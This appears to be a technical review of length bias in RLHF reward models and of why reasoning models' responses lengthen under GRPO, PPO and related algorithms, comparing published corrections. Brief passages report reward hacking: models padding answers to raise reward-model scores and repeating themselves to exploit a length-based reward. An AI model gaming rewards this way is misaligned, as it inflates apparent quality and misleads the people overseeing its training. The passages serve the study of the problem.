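A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If reward rose with length up to some point and then fell, the correlation could be zero even though length determined the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the curve relating reward to length take any shape.

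They first trained an ordinary reward model without correcting its preference for length. Next they trained a small network to output, from an answer's token count alone, a number that correlated as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally they resumed training the reward model on people's choices, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's output. They alternated between the two networks, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the small one could track whatever preference for length remained.

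The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A constant penalty per token would fit this curve badly, because a penalty large enough to correct the scores of short answers would overcorrect those of long ones. The curve describes only one reward model trained on one set of conversations, though, and curves for other models may bend at different lengths.

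Zhao and colleagues split the test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer, and included their own version of ODIN for comparison.

| Base model and method | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
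| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The fitted curve greatly narrowed the gap between the two accuracies, from 33 points to 3 with Gemma, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

Correcting the reward models made answers shorter without making them worse. When the corrected Qwen reward model picked the best of eight sampled answers, their average length fell from 148 tokens to 125, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. When it relabelled 8,000 pairs for direct preference optimisation, the trained model's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. That model's win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3% without any adjustment for length, even though the judge may favour long answers. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, rose slightly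 from 17.4% to 19.0%.

The team didn't run PPO because they considered it too compute-intensive and too sensitive to its settings. Choosing among eight finished answers puts far less pressure on a reward model than thousands of training updates do. Some preference for length could survive this correction and grow over those updates.

### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (AAAI 2026), Kim, Oh and Lee tried to separate padding from useful content by constructing new examples, a method called counterfactual data augmentation.

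Kim and colleagues test whether a reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B because of length. They have GPT-4o-mini rewrite A at B's length without changing its meaning. If the reward model now scores the rewritten A below B, they conclude that length decided the original comparison, and they add a training pair in which B is preferred to the rewritten A. GPT-4o-mini also writes a version of A with the same length but worse content, for instance with details removed, and they add a second pair in which the original A is preferred. The two answers in each pair are the same length, so the reward model can't use length to choose between them.

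They applied the test to about 50,000 pairs, with an average of nine or ten length-changed comparisons for each. In 47% of the pairs, changing the length alone reversed the reward model's choice more than half the time. That figure doesn't represent the whole dataset, because they had selected only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. The new labels also come from a reward model's reversals, not from people comparing B with the rewritten A.

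Kim and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model with PPO. Replacing the ordinary reward model with the corrected one cut average response length by 45%. The length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and the unadjusted rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%.

It isn't clear why the gain was so large, because the corrected reward model was still inaccurate. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. Every reward model in the study also scored about 50% on the original RewardBench, a standard test where guessing would score the same. The gain may have come more from removing a misleading signal than from adding a better one.

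Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation either. Kim and colleagues' reimplementation of ODIN shortened answers about as much as the other correction, but its length-adjusted win rate was 12.2%, below the 17.0% of the model before PPO. The reimplementation used a smaller base model than the original ODIN and may not represent it fairly. Still, the two corrections had opposite effects on quality, so how length is removed matters as well as how much.

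### How much preference for length should remain?

People sometimes have good reasons to prefer longer answers, such as when a summary needs supporting evidence or a user asks for detail. Zhao and colleagues raise both cases as a limitation of their own method, and say it remains an open question whether the right correlation between length and preference is zero. ODIN and the fitted curve both aim for zero, so they treat everything that correlates with length as an error, including any information that takes extra words.

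Overcorrection could also affect only some prompts. If half the prompts in a dataset ask for a date and half ask for an explanation, longer answers might be worse for the first half and better for the second. A reward model whose scores had no correlation with length across the whole dataset might still favour padded answers to the date questions, if it penalised full explanations enough to compensate.

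Bharadwaj and colleagues propose that a reward model should instead choose the wordier version about as often as people do, whatever that rate is. They continued training reward models on extra pairs that labelled the exaggerated version as worse. The average gap between the models' rate and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and overall performance on RewardBench held steady. Even with the rates closer, the models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of individual pairs, down from 39.4%.

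The rewriting method also avoids some of the problem because it changes an answer's length while trying to keep its meaning fixed, so a longer answer that says more can still earn a higher score. This depends on the rewriting model keeping everything important, but shortening an explanation can remove a useful example without strictly changing the meaning.

For the same reason, a correlation between length and reward in a recent reward model is hard to interpret. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the original test, Fein and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.37 for a model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. Some of that may be justified, if the better answers in the test are longer. They also tried a length correction that they had developed on other data. The Skywork model's correlation barely changed and the Allen Institute model's rose to 0.44, so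 a correction that works on one set of answers can fail or backfire on another.

### Shortening answers without correcting the reward model

In September 2026, Weng and colleagues published a method for training the policy to reach similar reward model scores with fewer tokens. They accept the reward model's scores as given and leave aside how much length it should favour. Their argument starts from a flaw in methods that include length in the reward before computing advantages.

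Suppose four responses to one prompt earn 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66. The mean is 0.63, so the third response is slightly above average, and training should make it more likely. If the first response then gets a bonus of 0.10 for being short, the mean rises to 0.655 and the third response falls below it. Training now discourages the third response, although its length and score have not changed.

Rescaling rewards by length commonly reverses the sign of advantages in open-ended tasks because the scores are often close together. When Weng and colleagues rescaled the rewards of stored responses by length, as Li and colleagues do, 11.73% of advantages changed sign, averaged over three sources of reward. The share fell to 0.30% when they reduced the same scores to two levels, like a right-or-wrong check. Length control designed for right-or-wrong checks may therefore work worse when a reward model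 supplies the score.

Reversing advantages does some harm. On Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues' method kept 75.5% of the quality gain from ordinary training. Setting every reversed advantage to zero raised that to 86.8% and shortened answers by almost the same amount.

The new method rules reversals out by computing advantages from the quality scores alone and then applying

adjusted advantage = quality advantage + λ · h

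where h, which lies between 0 and 1, is above 0 only for the shorter of the above-average responses. A longer good response loses nothing, which partly meets the objection about overcorrection. The strength λ grows when the good responses have similar scores and shrinks when their scores differ clearly, so brevity counts most when there is little quality to choose between.

The method kept 98.4% of the quality gain on GLM-4.7-Flash and 102.0% on Qwen3-4B, with responses about 30% shorter than under ordinary training. Li and colleagues' method and the one NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano kept between 68.3% and 75.5%. Two variants of the first method also kept less of the gain on Qwen3-4B. A bonus of fixed strength kept 82.0% of the gain, even though it reversed no signs, and extending the bonus to below-average responses kept 74.6%. The Qwen results average three training runs, but each GLM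 result comes from one.

The reward model is unchanged, so the "quality" advantage may still partly reward length. A padded answer that scores above average keeps its positive advantage, and the bonus can only favour a shorter answer if it also scored well.

Weng and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a language model's grades, once using a list of criteria for each prompt and once using a single overall score. Ordinary training still lengthened Qwen3-4B's responses, from 3,792 tokens to 4,125 with the criteria and 4,248 with the overall score. With the bonus, responses averaged 2,960 and 3,016 tokens respectively, and both runs kept 99.4% of their gains. The extra length was therefore not specific to one reward model, although a language model's grades can favour length too.

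## Why do responses lengthen when the reward is a checked answer?

A program that only checks whether the final answer is correct gives no credit for length, so the reward contains no preference for long responses that developers could remove. Models trained with such programs still often write much longer responses. Some of that growth comes from the training algorithm, and small changes to the loss can stop or reverse it.

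### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the chain of thought between the required markers. The team avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs.

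Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 30 competition maths problems in AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Average response length on the training questions increased throughout, and chains of thought ran to thousands of tokens.

Guo and colleagues interpret the growth in response length as the model learning to think for longer. They describe the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", and say it encouraged habits such as checking a step or trying another approach. At one point in training, which they call an "aha moment", the word "wait" suddenly became more common. Accuracy and length rose together, which fits this interpretation, but the same could happen if the model were improving while the algorithm separately lengthened its responses.

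The team did intervene once, at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and length both jumped. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer can't earn the reward for correctness, so the old limit had probably been holding length down. Accuracy may have risen because the reasoning improved, or just because more responses reached an answer.

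The KL penalty can also limit length. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, so longer responses accumulate a larger penalty, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this may stop responses from growing. Their version of GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. They also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, which let the trained model drift much further from its starting point.

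### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to GRPO's formula. Without the KL penalty, GRPO maximizes the average over prompts of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ]

Here G is the number of responses in the group, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the probability the model now gives token t with the probability it gave when it wrote the response, and the clip is PPO's limit on the size of each update, set by ε. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is

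(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / |oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of response i)

Each token's weight is therefore its response's advantage divided by the response's length.

This division does not follow from the goal of raising the average reward. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The gradient of the average reward therefore weights every token by the advantage alone.

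To see how the unequal weights lengthen responses, suppose the model's first token commits it to one of two wrong solutions, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Both have an advantage of −1 because another response in the group was right. If p is the probability of the long solution, the average update shifts the balance toward it by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p) · (token weight in the long solution − token weight in the short one)

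Without the division, both weights are −1 and the balance between the two solutions doesn't change. Dividing makes the weights −0.001 for the long solution and −0.01 for the short one. The difference of +0.009 shifts the balance toward the long solution, even though training discourages both. If both solutions were correct, the sign would flip and the model would shift toward the short one.

It isn't clear whether this flaw lengthened R1-Zero's own responses. Liu and colleagues analysed the formula from the paper that introduced GRPO, but Guo and colleagues later printed a different one, which compares the probabilities of whole responses and doesn't divide by length. The code used to train R1-Zero may still have divided by length. PPO's formula doesn't include that division either, yet Liu and colleagues found it in all five popular open-source implementations they examined, some of which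 were older than GRPO.

They suspect that programmers carried over the habit of dividing by length from pretraining, where developers pack text into contexts of a fixed length and the division treats every token alike. Two of the five programs came from projects trying to reproduce R1-Zero, so the growth in response length those projects reported may partly reflect the same flaw.

### Training without the division

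Liu and colleagues removed the division and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In code, this means dividing every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by the response's own length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with each algorithm on competition maths questions, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

Response length at first rose along with the reward under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, but Dr. GRPO's did not. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same.

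The late growth in length under GRPO therefore seems to be caused by the algorithm, since the nearly identical Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy without it. However, Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gave extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never got right. Removing it could affect length too, because the model may write more on hard questions.

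The early growth could have occurred because right answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, and GRPO amplifies that difference even with equal token weights. Right answers could have been longer because the extra reasoning was useful, or because a longer response is more likely to contain a complete solution, even if the reasoning is no better.

The team repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B after further pretraining on maths text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, much as they had for R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run could easily have concluded that long reasoning was emerging in a new family of models.

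Liu and colleagues also questioned whether the "aha moment" was new. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 maths questions before any reinforcement learning, and some of its answers already contained phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but its self-reflection didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified behaviour already present in the base model. Guo and colleagues themselves say that the pretraining data contained many worked solutions, and that some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

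### A second account, based on PPO

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that responses lengthen mainly because the model keeps getting negative rewards. On this account, the extra text sometimes happens to reach a right answer and training then reinforces it, so the accuracy is a by-product of the length.

Their main argument concerns PPO's extra network, the value network, which predicts the final reward at every token. Let δₜ be the change in that prediction from one token to the next, with the actual reward standing in for the next prediction at the end of the response. The advantage of token t is

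Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is usually 0.95. If the predictions hardly move until the end, only the final surprise matters, meaning the reward minus the last prediction. Call it R. The last token gets R, the one before it gets 0.95R, and a token 100 places earlier gets about 0.006R. However long the response is, these advantages add up to no more than R / (1 − λ), or 20R. When the code averages the loss over T tokens, the result is roughly

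loss ≈ −20R / T

For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 if the response is 1,000 tokens long and 0.001 if it is 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. Setting λ to 1 would remove this dependence on length, but errors in the value network's predictions could then have a much larger effect on long responses.

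One experiment used PPO to train a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems it had consistently failed to solve, even after many attempts. Every response earned the same reward of −0.5. The responses still grew longer during training, and the loss fell as they lengthened.

Every response in this run received the same reward, so longer responses can't have been rewarded more. The run is therefore good evidence that PPO can lengthen responses for reasons unrelated to reasoning, though it involved only one small model and four problems. The matching curves for loss and length are weaker evidence, because averaging over T lowers the loss whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause.

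The argument also depends on the value network continuing to overestimate the reward. Once it predicted −0.5 for these four problems, R would be zero and the pressure would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues expect its predictions to be slow to reach that value, because they start near zero and a penalty keeps them close to their previous values.

### Does a lower loss push the model toward longer answers?

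A lower loss for long answers doesn't show that training makes the model more likely to write them. The algorithm computes the gradient on responses the model has already written, so it can only change the probabilities of the tokens in those responses and can't reduce the loss by lengthening one.

In GRPO, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes the same loss at the start of an update whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000, because the sum over tokens grows in proportion to length and is then divided by length. Fatemi and colleagues use this fact to object to the analysis by Liu and colleagues. But the gradient on any one token is still ten times as large in the shorter answer, and the gradient determines how the model changes.

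Fatemi and colleagues' second result does concern the gradient, specifically its effect on the end token. Making that token less probable where the response ended reduces the loss if the response had a negative advantage, and making it more probable reduces the loss if the advantage was positive. Training on a wrong answer therefore makes the model less likely to stop where it did. This holds with or without the division by length, so it would also apply to Dr. GRPO.

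But this alone doesn't show that responses get longer, because training also discourages every other token in a wrong answer, including those the model used to continue writing. Suppose 100 wrong attempts, each with an advantage of −1, reach the same point, where the model has a 1% chance of ending. One attempt ends there and the other 99 continue. The one that ends lowers the end token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, by 0.99 units. Each of the others discourages the token it continued with, which raises the end token's logit by 0.01, so together they raise it by 0.99 and cancel the decrease.

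Dividing by length upsets this balance. If the attempt that ended had 100 tokens and the others went on to 1,000, the push against ending is 0.99/100, about 0.0099, and the push in favour of ending is 0.99/1,000, about 0.001, so the model becomes less likely to stop.

PPO's λ can favor longer wrong answers even when the loss isn't divided by response length. Suppose one failed attempt ends at a given token, while others continue for 900 more tokens before failing. The attempt that ends gets the full penalty at that token. In the others, the penalty is multiplied by λ 900 times before it reaches that token, so almost nothing is left. Training therefore penalizes stopping more than continuing, and Fatemi and colleagues can be right that PPO lengthens failing responses, even though a low loss isn't the reason.

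Useful reasoning can also lengthen responses by changing the probability of the same token. If a few of the 99 attempts that continued had reached the right answer, training would have reinforced the tokens they continued with, and the model would have become less likely to stop at that point.

When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model on four unsolvable olympiad problems, responses grew under PPO and shrank under GRPO, and the model solved nothing in either case. Because every response was wrong, all the advantages in GRPO were zero and only the KL penalty remained. They report that the model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, although their plot tracks the shortest responses, so the average may have fallen less. They suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty, but that can't be the full explanation, because the penalty is already at its minimum when the model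 hasn't changed.

The account also predicts that responses will shorten on problems the model can sometimes solve, since positive rewards favour stopping. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time on average. Accuracy rose and length fell on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. R1-Zero's responses lengthened as its accuracy rose, so this pattern isn't universal. One difference is that the smaller model used by Fatemi and colleagues had already learned to write long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and had more to trim.

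### Training on right or wrong answers alone

If wrong answers cause the growth, training on right answers alone should prevent it. *RL in Name Only?* tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. One version of the training only made right answers more probable. Another also made wrong answers less probable, and a third was ordinary GRPO. All responses had a limit of 1,024 tokens.

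When the model was trained only on right answers, its right answers stayed roughly the same length, and its wrong answers stayed about as long as the right ones. In the other two versions, right answers grew slightly, while wrong answers first got shorter and then grew substantially. The researchers attribute the increase to the division by length, but they didn't repeat the training without it, so the experiment shows only that learning from wrong answers contributed.

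Part of the increase could also come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong. As a model improves, its remaining errors are increasingly on hard problems, where it may always have written more. The average wrong answer would then lengthen even if the model wrote no more on any given problem. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the model trained on right answers alone also improved, from near zero to 53.6% accuracy, without the same growth. But it improved less than the GRPO model, which reached 71.4%.

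The same researchers also trained only on wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this worked nearly as well as GRPO, with 76.0% accuracy against 78.2%. On Countdown, accuracy was 0%. Discouraging mistakes may be enough when the model already gives right answers fairly often. Before training, its accuracy was 22.7% on GSM8K and 0.09% on Countdown.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, 2025) ran a similar test on models that already wrote long chains of thought. They computed advantages from the full group of responses, then dropped either the right or the wrong ones before updating the model. They report accuracy, not length, but they also tested each model with its output limited to 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768. A model that depends on long responses should lose more accuracy under the tighter limit. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter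 model, first with ordinary GRPO and then with the correction from Liu and colleagues.

| Trained on | AIME 2024 accuracy | Lost under the 8,192 limit | AMC 2023 accuracy | Lost under the 8,192 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, GRPO | 35.0% | 5.3 points | 68.8% | 4.8 points |
| Right answers, GRPO | 34.0% | 3.8 points | 69.5% | 2.4 points |
| Wrong answers, corrected | 33.2% | 4.9 points | 68.3% | 4.2 points |
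| Right answers, corrected | 33.7% | 3.7 points | 68.7% | 2.6 points |

Before this training, the model scored 28.8% on AIME and 62.7% on AMC, so training on right answers and training on wrong answers both helped. Under the limit, scores fell more for the models trained on wrong answers, and removing the division by length barely narrowed the gap. If these losses reflect length, the division explains only a small part of the difference between learning from right and wrong answers.

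The training limit is another possible explanation. Mu and colleagues also limited responses to 8,192 tokens during training, and a response had to finish to count as right. Every right answer the model learned from therefore fit within the limit, while the wrong answers could include responses that were cut off. Training on the right answers would then teach the model to stay within the limit under either formula.

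### An algorithm that shortens responses

The division by length can also make responses collapse. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO designed to make training more stable, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It replaces the separate probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response,

s = (probability of the response now / probability when written)^(1/|o|)

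The exponent keeps s on a similar scale for short and long responses. In the gradient, the exponent becomes the same factor of 1/|o| as in GRPO, so GSPO also favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

In GRPO these two tendencies partly offset each other. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so right and wrong answers have equal total weight.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GSPO loses this balance through clipping. Once s passes a limit, the whole response stops contributing to the update, rather than just a few of its tokens. In their experiments, a right answer dropped out when s rose above 1.0025, and a wrong one when s fell below 0.998. Wrong answers had less room, so more of them dropped out. The remaining updates came mostly from right answers, where the division favours shorter responses.

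Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text, was trained with GRPO and with GSPO under otherwise identical settings. Its responses became longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. The reward was the same in both runs, so the loss must have caused the difference.

The training questions also affected length. Under GSPO, response length collapsed when the team used only ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and general science. When they added a set of harder maths problems, responses grew under the same algorithm. The team attributes this to the maths problems needing more complex reasoning, so that longer responses are right more often. The loss can strengthen or weaken this tendency, but it doesn't completely determine whether responses lengthen.

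LUSPO, a corrected version of GSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. The table compares the two algorithms on text-only maths, with average response lengths from the validation set.

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO → LUSPO | AIME 2025, GSPO → LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% → 14.7% | 11.2% → 13.9% |
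| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% → 83.6% | 59.2% → 76.3% |

Cancelling the division made responses about 50% to 60% longer here, whereas in the Dr. GRPO experiments it stopped them from growing. The two results are consistent if wrong answers dominated the effect on length in GRPO and right answers dominated it in GSPO. An "unbiased" objective therefore doesn't necessarily produce shorter responses. Removing the division removes one artificial influence on length, and how length then changes depends on which responses are right.

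Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the faster growth in response length under LUSPO as a sign of greater ability. The accuracy gains are substantial, but the correction changed both how strongly the model learned from each response and how much it wrote, so the extra tokens may not have caused the gains.

### When length earns a reward of its own

In all of these experiments, the lengthening came from the loss or from the link between length and correct answers. Developers can also reward length directly. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combined an answer checker with a reward that depended on length. Correct answers received more reward if they were short, while wrong answers were penalized less if they were long. This was meant to encourage the model to keep working on problems it hadn't solved.

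GRPO's division by length creates similar incentives as an accident of the loss, whereas here they were part of the reward. The model learned to exploit them. With enough training, it lengthened its chains of thought on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving more of those questions. Penalising repeated phrases reduced the problem.

This is length exploitation in the same sense as padding a chat answer to raise a reward model's score, even though a program checked every final answer. The checker couldn't prevent it, because writing more was the easiest way left to raise the reward on questions the model was going to get wrong.

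## Does the extra reasoning cause the extra accuracy?

A training algorithm can lengthen responses for no good reason, but the extra tokens may still help the model reach right answers. Length and accuracy figures rarely show whether they do, partly because people compare three different things. Some compare one model at different points in training, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose response length and accuracy rose together. Some compare a model's answers to different questions, where right answers are usually shorter than wrong ones. Others compare several answers to the same question. These comparisons can give opposite results, and none shows what would happen if the same model reasoned for longer.

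### Right and wrong answers to different questions

Fatemi and colleagues compared the average length of right and wrong answers from four models on three benchmarks. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate R1, averaged 6,953 tokens over 64 right answers and 14,576 over 56 wrong ones. Wrong answers were longer on average for every model on every benchmark, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers conclude that concise reasoning and accuracy are strongly correlated.

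These averages mix easy and hard questions. Suppose a model tries an easy question ten times, writing 4,000 tokens each time, and gets it right nine times. It then tries a hard question ten times, writing 16,000 tokens each time, and gets it right twice. Its eleven right answers average about 6,200 tokens and its nine wrong ones about 14,700, close to the figures for the real model. On each question, right and wrong answers are the same length, so the whole gap comes from the difference in difficulty.

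Models tend to write more on harder questions. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) sorted the AIME 2025 questions by how often a model had failed them before reinforcement learning. After training, responses were roughly 4,000 tokens long on the easiest quarter and more than 20,000 on the hardest. Difficulty must therefore explain some of the gap that Fatemi and colleagues found, but we can't tell how much from their averages.

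Length can also depend on how familiar a question is. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For each maze, the training text gave the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the best path. The number of steps A* needs is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its reasoning roughly followed the number of steps A* needed. On mazes from a different generator, the relationship disappeared. The model solved five of 100 grids without walls, which are trivial to cross, and on some it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

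This model learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and it failed on nearly all the open grids. The very long traces therefore show how much a model writes when it is failing, which may differ from how much a capable model writes on an easy task. Still, they show that a long chain of thought isn't reliable evidence that a question is hard.

### Several answers to the same question

Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Shrivastava and colleagues did this for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. Microsoft first trained it on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, then ran 100 steps of GRPO on maths problems. During GRPO, its responses grew from about 4,000 tokens to 14,000, even though the reward favoured shorter correct answers and the loss weighted every token equally.

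The team found that longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the AIME 2025 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Chance alone would give about half. AIME has 30 questions, so 72% is at most 21 of them, which is enough to show a fairly clear tendency but not to measure it precisely.

Even this comparison can't show that the extra reasoning did harm. For example, a model might try up to four approaches to a question, stopping as soon as one works. If each approach takes 3,000 tokens and works a third of the time, right answers average about 6,000 tokens. Wrong answers all take 12,000, because the model gives up only after all four approaches fail. Longer responses are therefore much more likely to be wrong, but making the model stop after its first approach would cut its accuracy from 80% to 33%.

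Shrivastava and colleagues also grouped the responses to hard questions by length. For most of the models they trained, accuracy peaked at around 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and then fell. They conclude that verbosity, more than difficulty, causes the errors in GRPO's long responses. But the imaginary model above would also show falling accuracy, even though it isn't verbose. To find out whether the extra reasoning affects accuracy, researchers have to vary the amount of reasoning, by cutting off a chain of thought partway or by training models to write different amounts.

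### Training runs in which length fell

Accuracy often improves during training while responses get shorter, so responses don't need to get longer for accuracy to improve. When Li and colleagues trained two R1-distilled models on maths using ordinary GRPO without a length penalty, both became more accurate on AIME 2024 while using fewer tokens. The table gives accuracy, with average length in tokens in brackets.

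| Model and test | Before training | After ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.0% (16,531) | 39.6% (13,054) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.9% (5,399) | 85.6% (7,138) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 52.4% (13,213) | 57.1% (11,079) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) |

On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, the same two models wrote more after training. The larger one used 1,000 extra tokens per problem, with no gain in accuracy. Plotting length for only one of these tests would leave out part of the result.

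Training capped responses at 16,384 tokens, which may explain why the AIME responses got shorter. The smaller model's AIME responses averaged about that length before training, so it could improve just by finishing sooner.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) raise the same possibility for code. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on short Python exercises and rewarded each response by the share of unit tests its program passed. Qwen3's average score on new exercises rose from 0.49 to a peak of 0.90, and GLM4's from 0.61 to 0.91. The median response got shorter, even though their version of GRPO divided each response's loss by its length, which can lengthen wrong answers. Early in training, many responses were repetitive and some used up all their tokens before giving an answer, so they can't say how much of the gain came from solving more exercises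 and how much from finishing more answers.

Fatemi and colleagues shortened the responses of two R1-distilled models by training them further with PPO on only eight maths problems, all of which the models could sometimes solve. On three maths benchmarks, responses became 37% to 63% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. The drops were small, but accuracy fell in all six comparisons, so some of the missing reasoning was probably useful. The researchers had chosen training checkpoints that gave short responses.

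On multiple-choice science questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1% as its average response length fell from 2,597 tokens to 821. Training on eight maths problems can't have taught it much science, but it may have taught the model to reach an answer and present it in the required form, which the reward encouraged.

### Training one model to several lengths

A better test is to train copies of one model in the same way except for how strongly the reward discourages length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, did this with three small models and several kinds of length penalty. One of the penalties, called ALP, sets the reward for a response to

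reward = correct − β · length · max(share right, 1/G)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, "share right" is the model's accuracy on that question, and G is the number of responses in the group. The penalty per token is larger on questions the model usually gets right. Raising β produces a model that writes less, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

Accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B peaked at an intermediate length on all four maths benchmarks under three different penalties, and on two coding benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, because the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised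 one.

On AIME 2025, by contrast, accuracy rose almost steadily with length, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these questions are harder, so even their longest-writing models hadn't reached the point where more length hurts. That is plausible, but each AIME has only 30 questions, and the team seems to have trained each version once. Their 64 attempts per question measured each model's score on those 30 questions precisely, but didn't show whether the models would rank in the same order on another 30. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the order was different on the next year's questions.

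The team ruled out two simple explanations for the peak in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The peak remained when every version trained for the same number of GPU-hours, so it wasn't due to models with strong penalties learning less because they process fewer tokens in the same number of steps. Doubling the test's response limit from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 made little difference, so the peak wasn't due to the lower limit cutting off long responses either. Most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. Some of them may have been stuck in endless loops, in which case part of the decline comes from failing to stop.

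### When the most common answer improves but single answers don't

Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question and identified the most frequent one. They distinguish sample accuracy, the share of all sampled answers that are right, from mode accuracy, the share of questions whose most frequent answer is right. They also measure mode leakage, the average share of samples that differ from the most frequent answer.

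In an invented example, two versions of a model try three problems ten times each.

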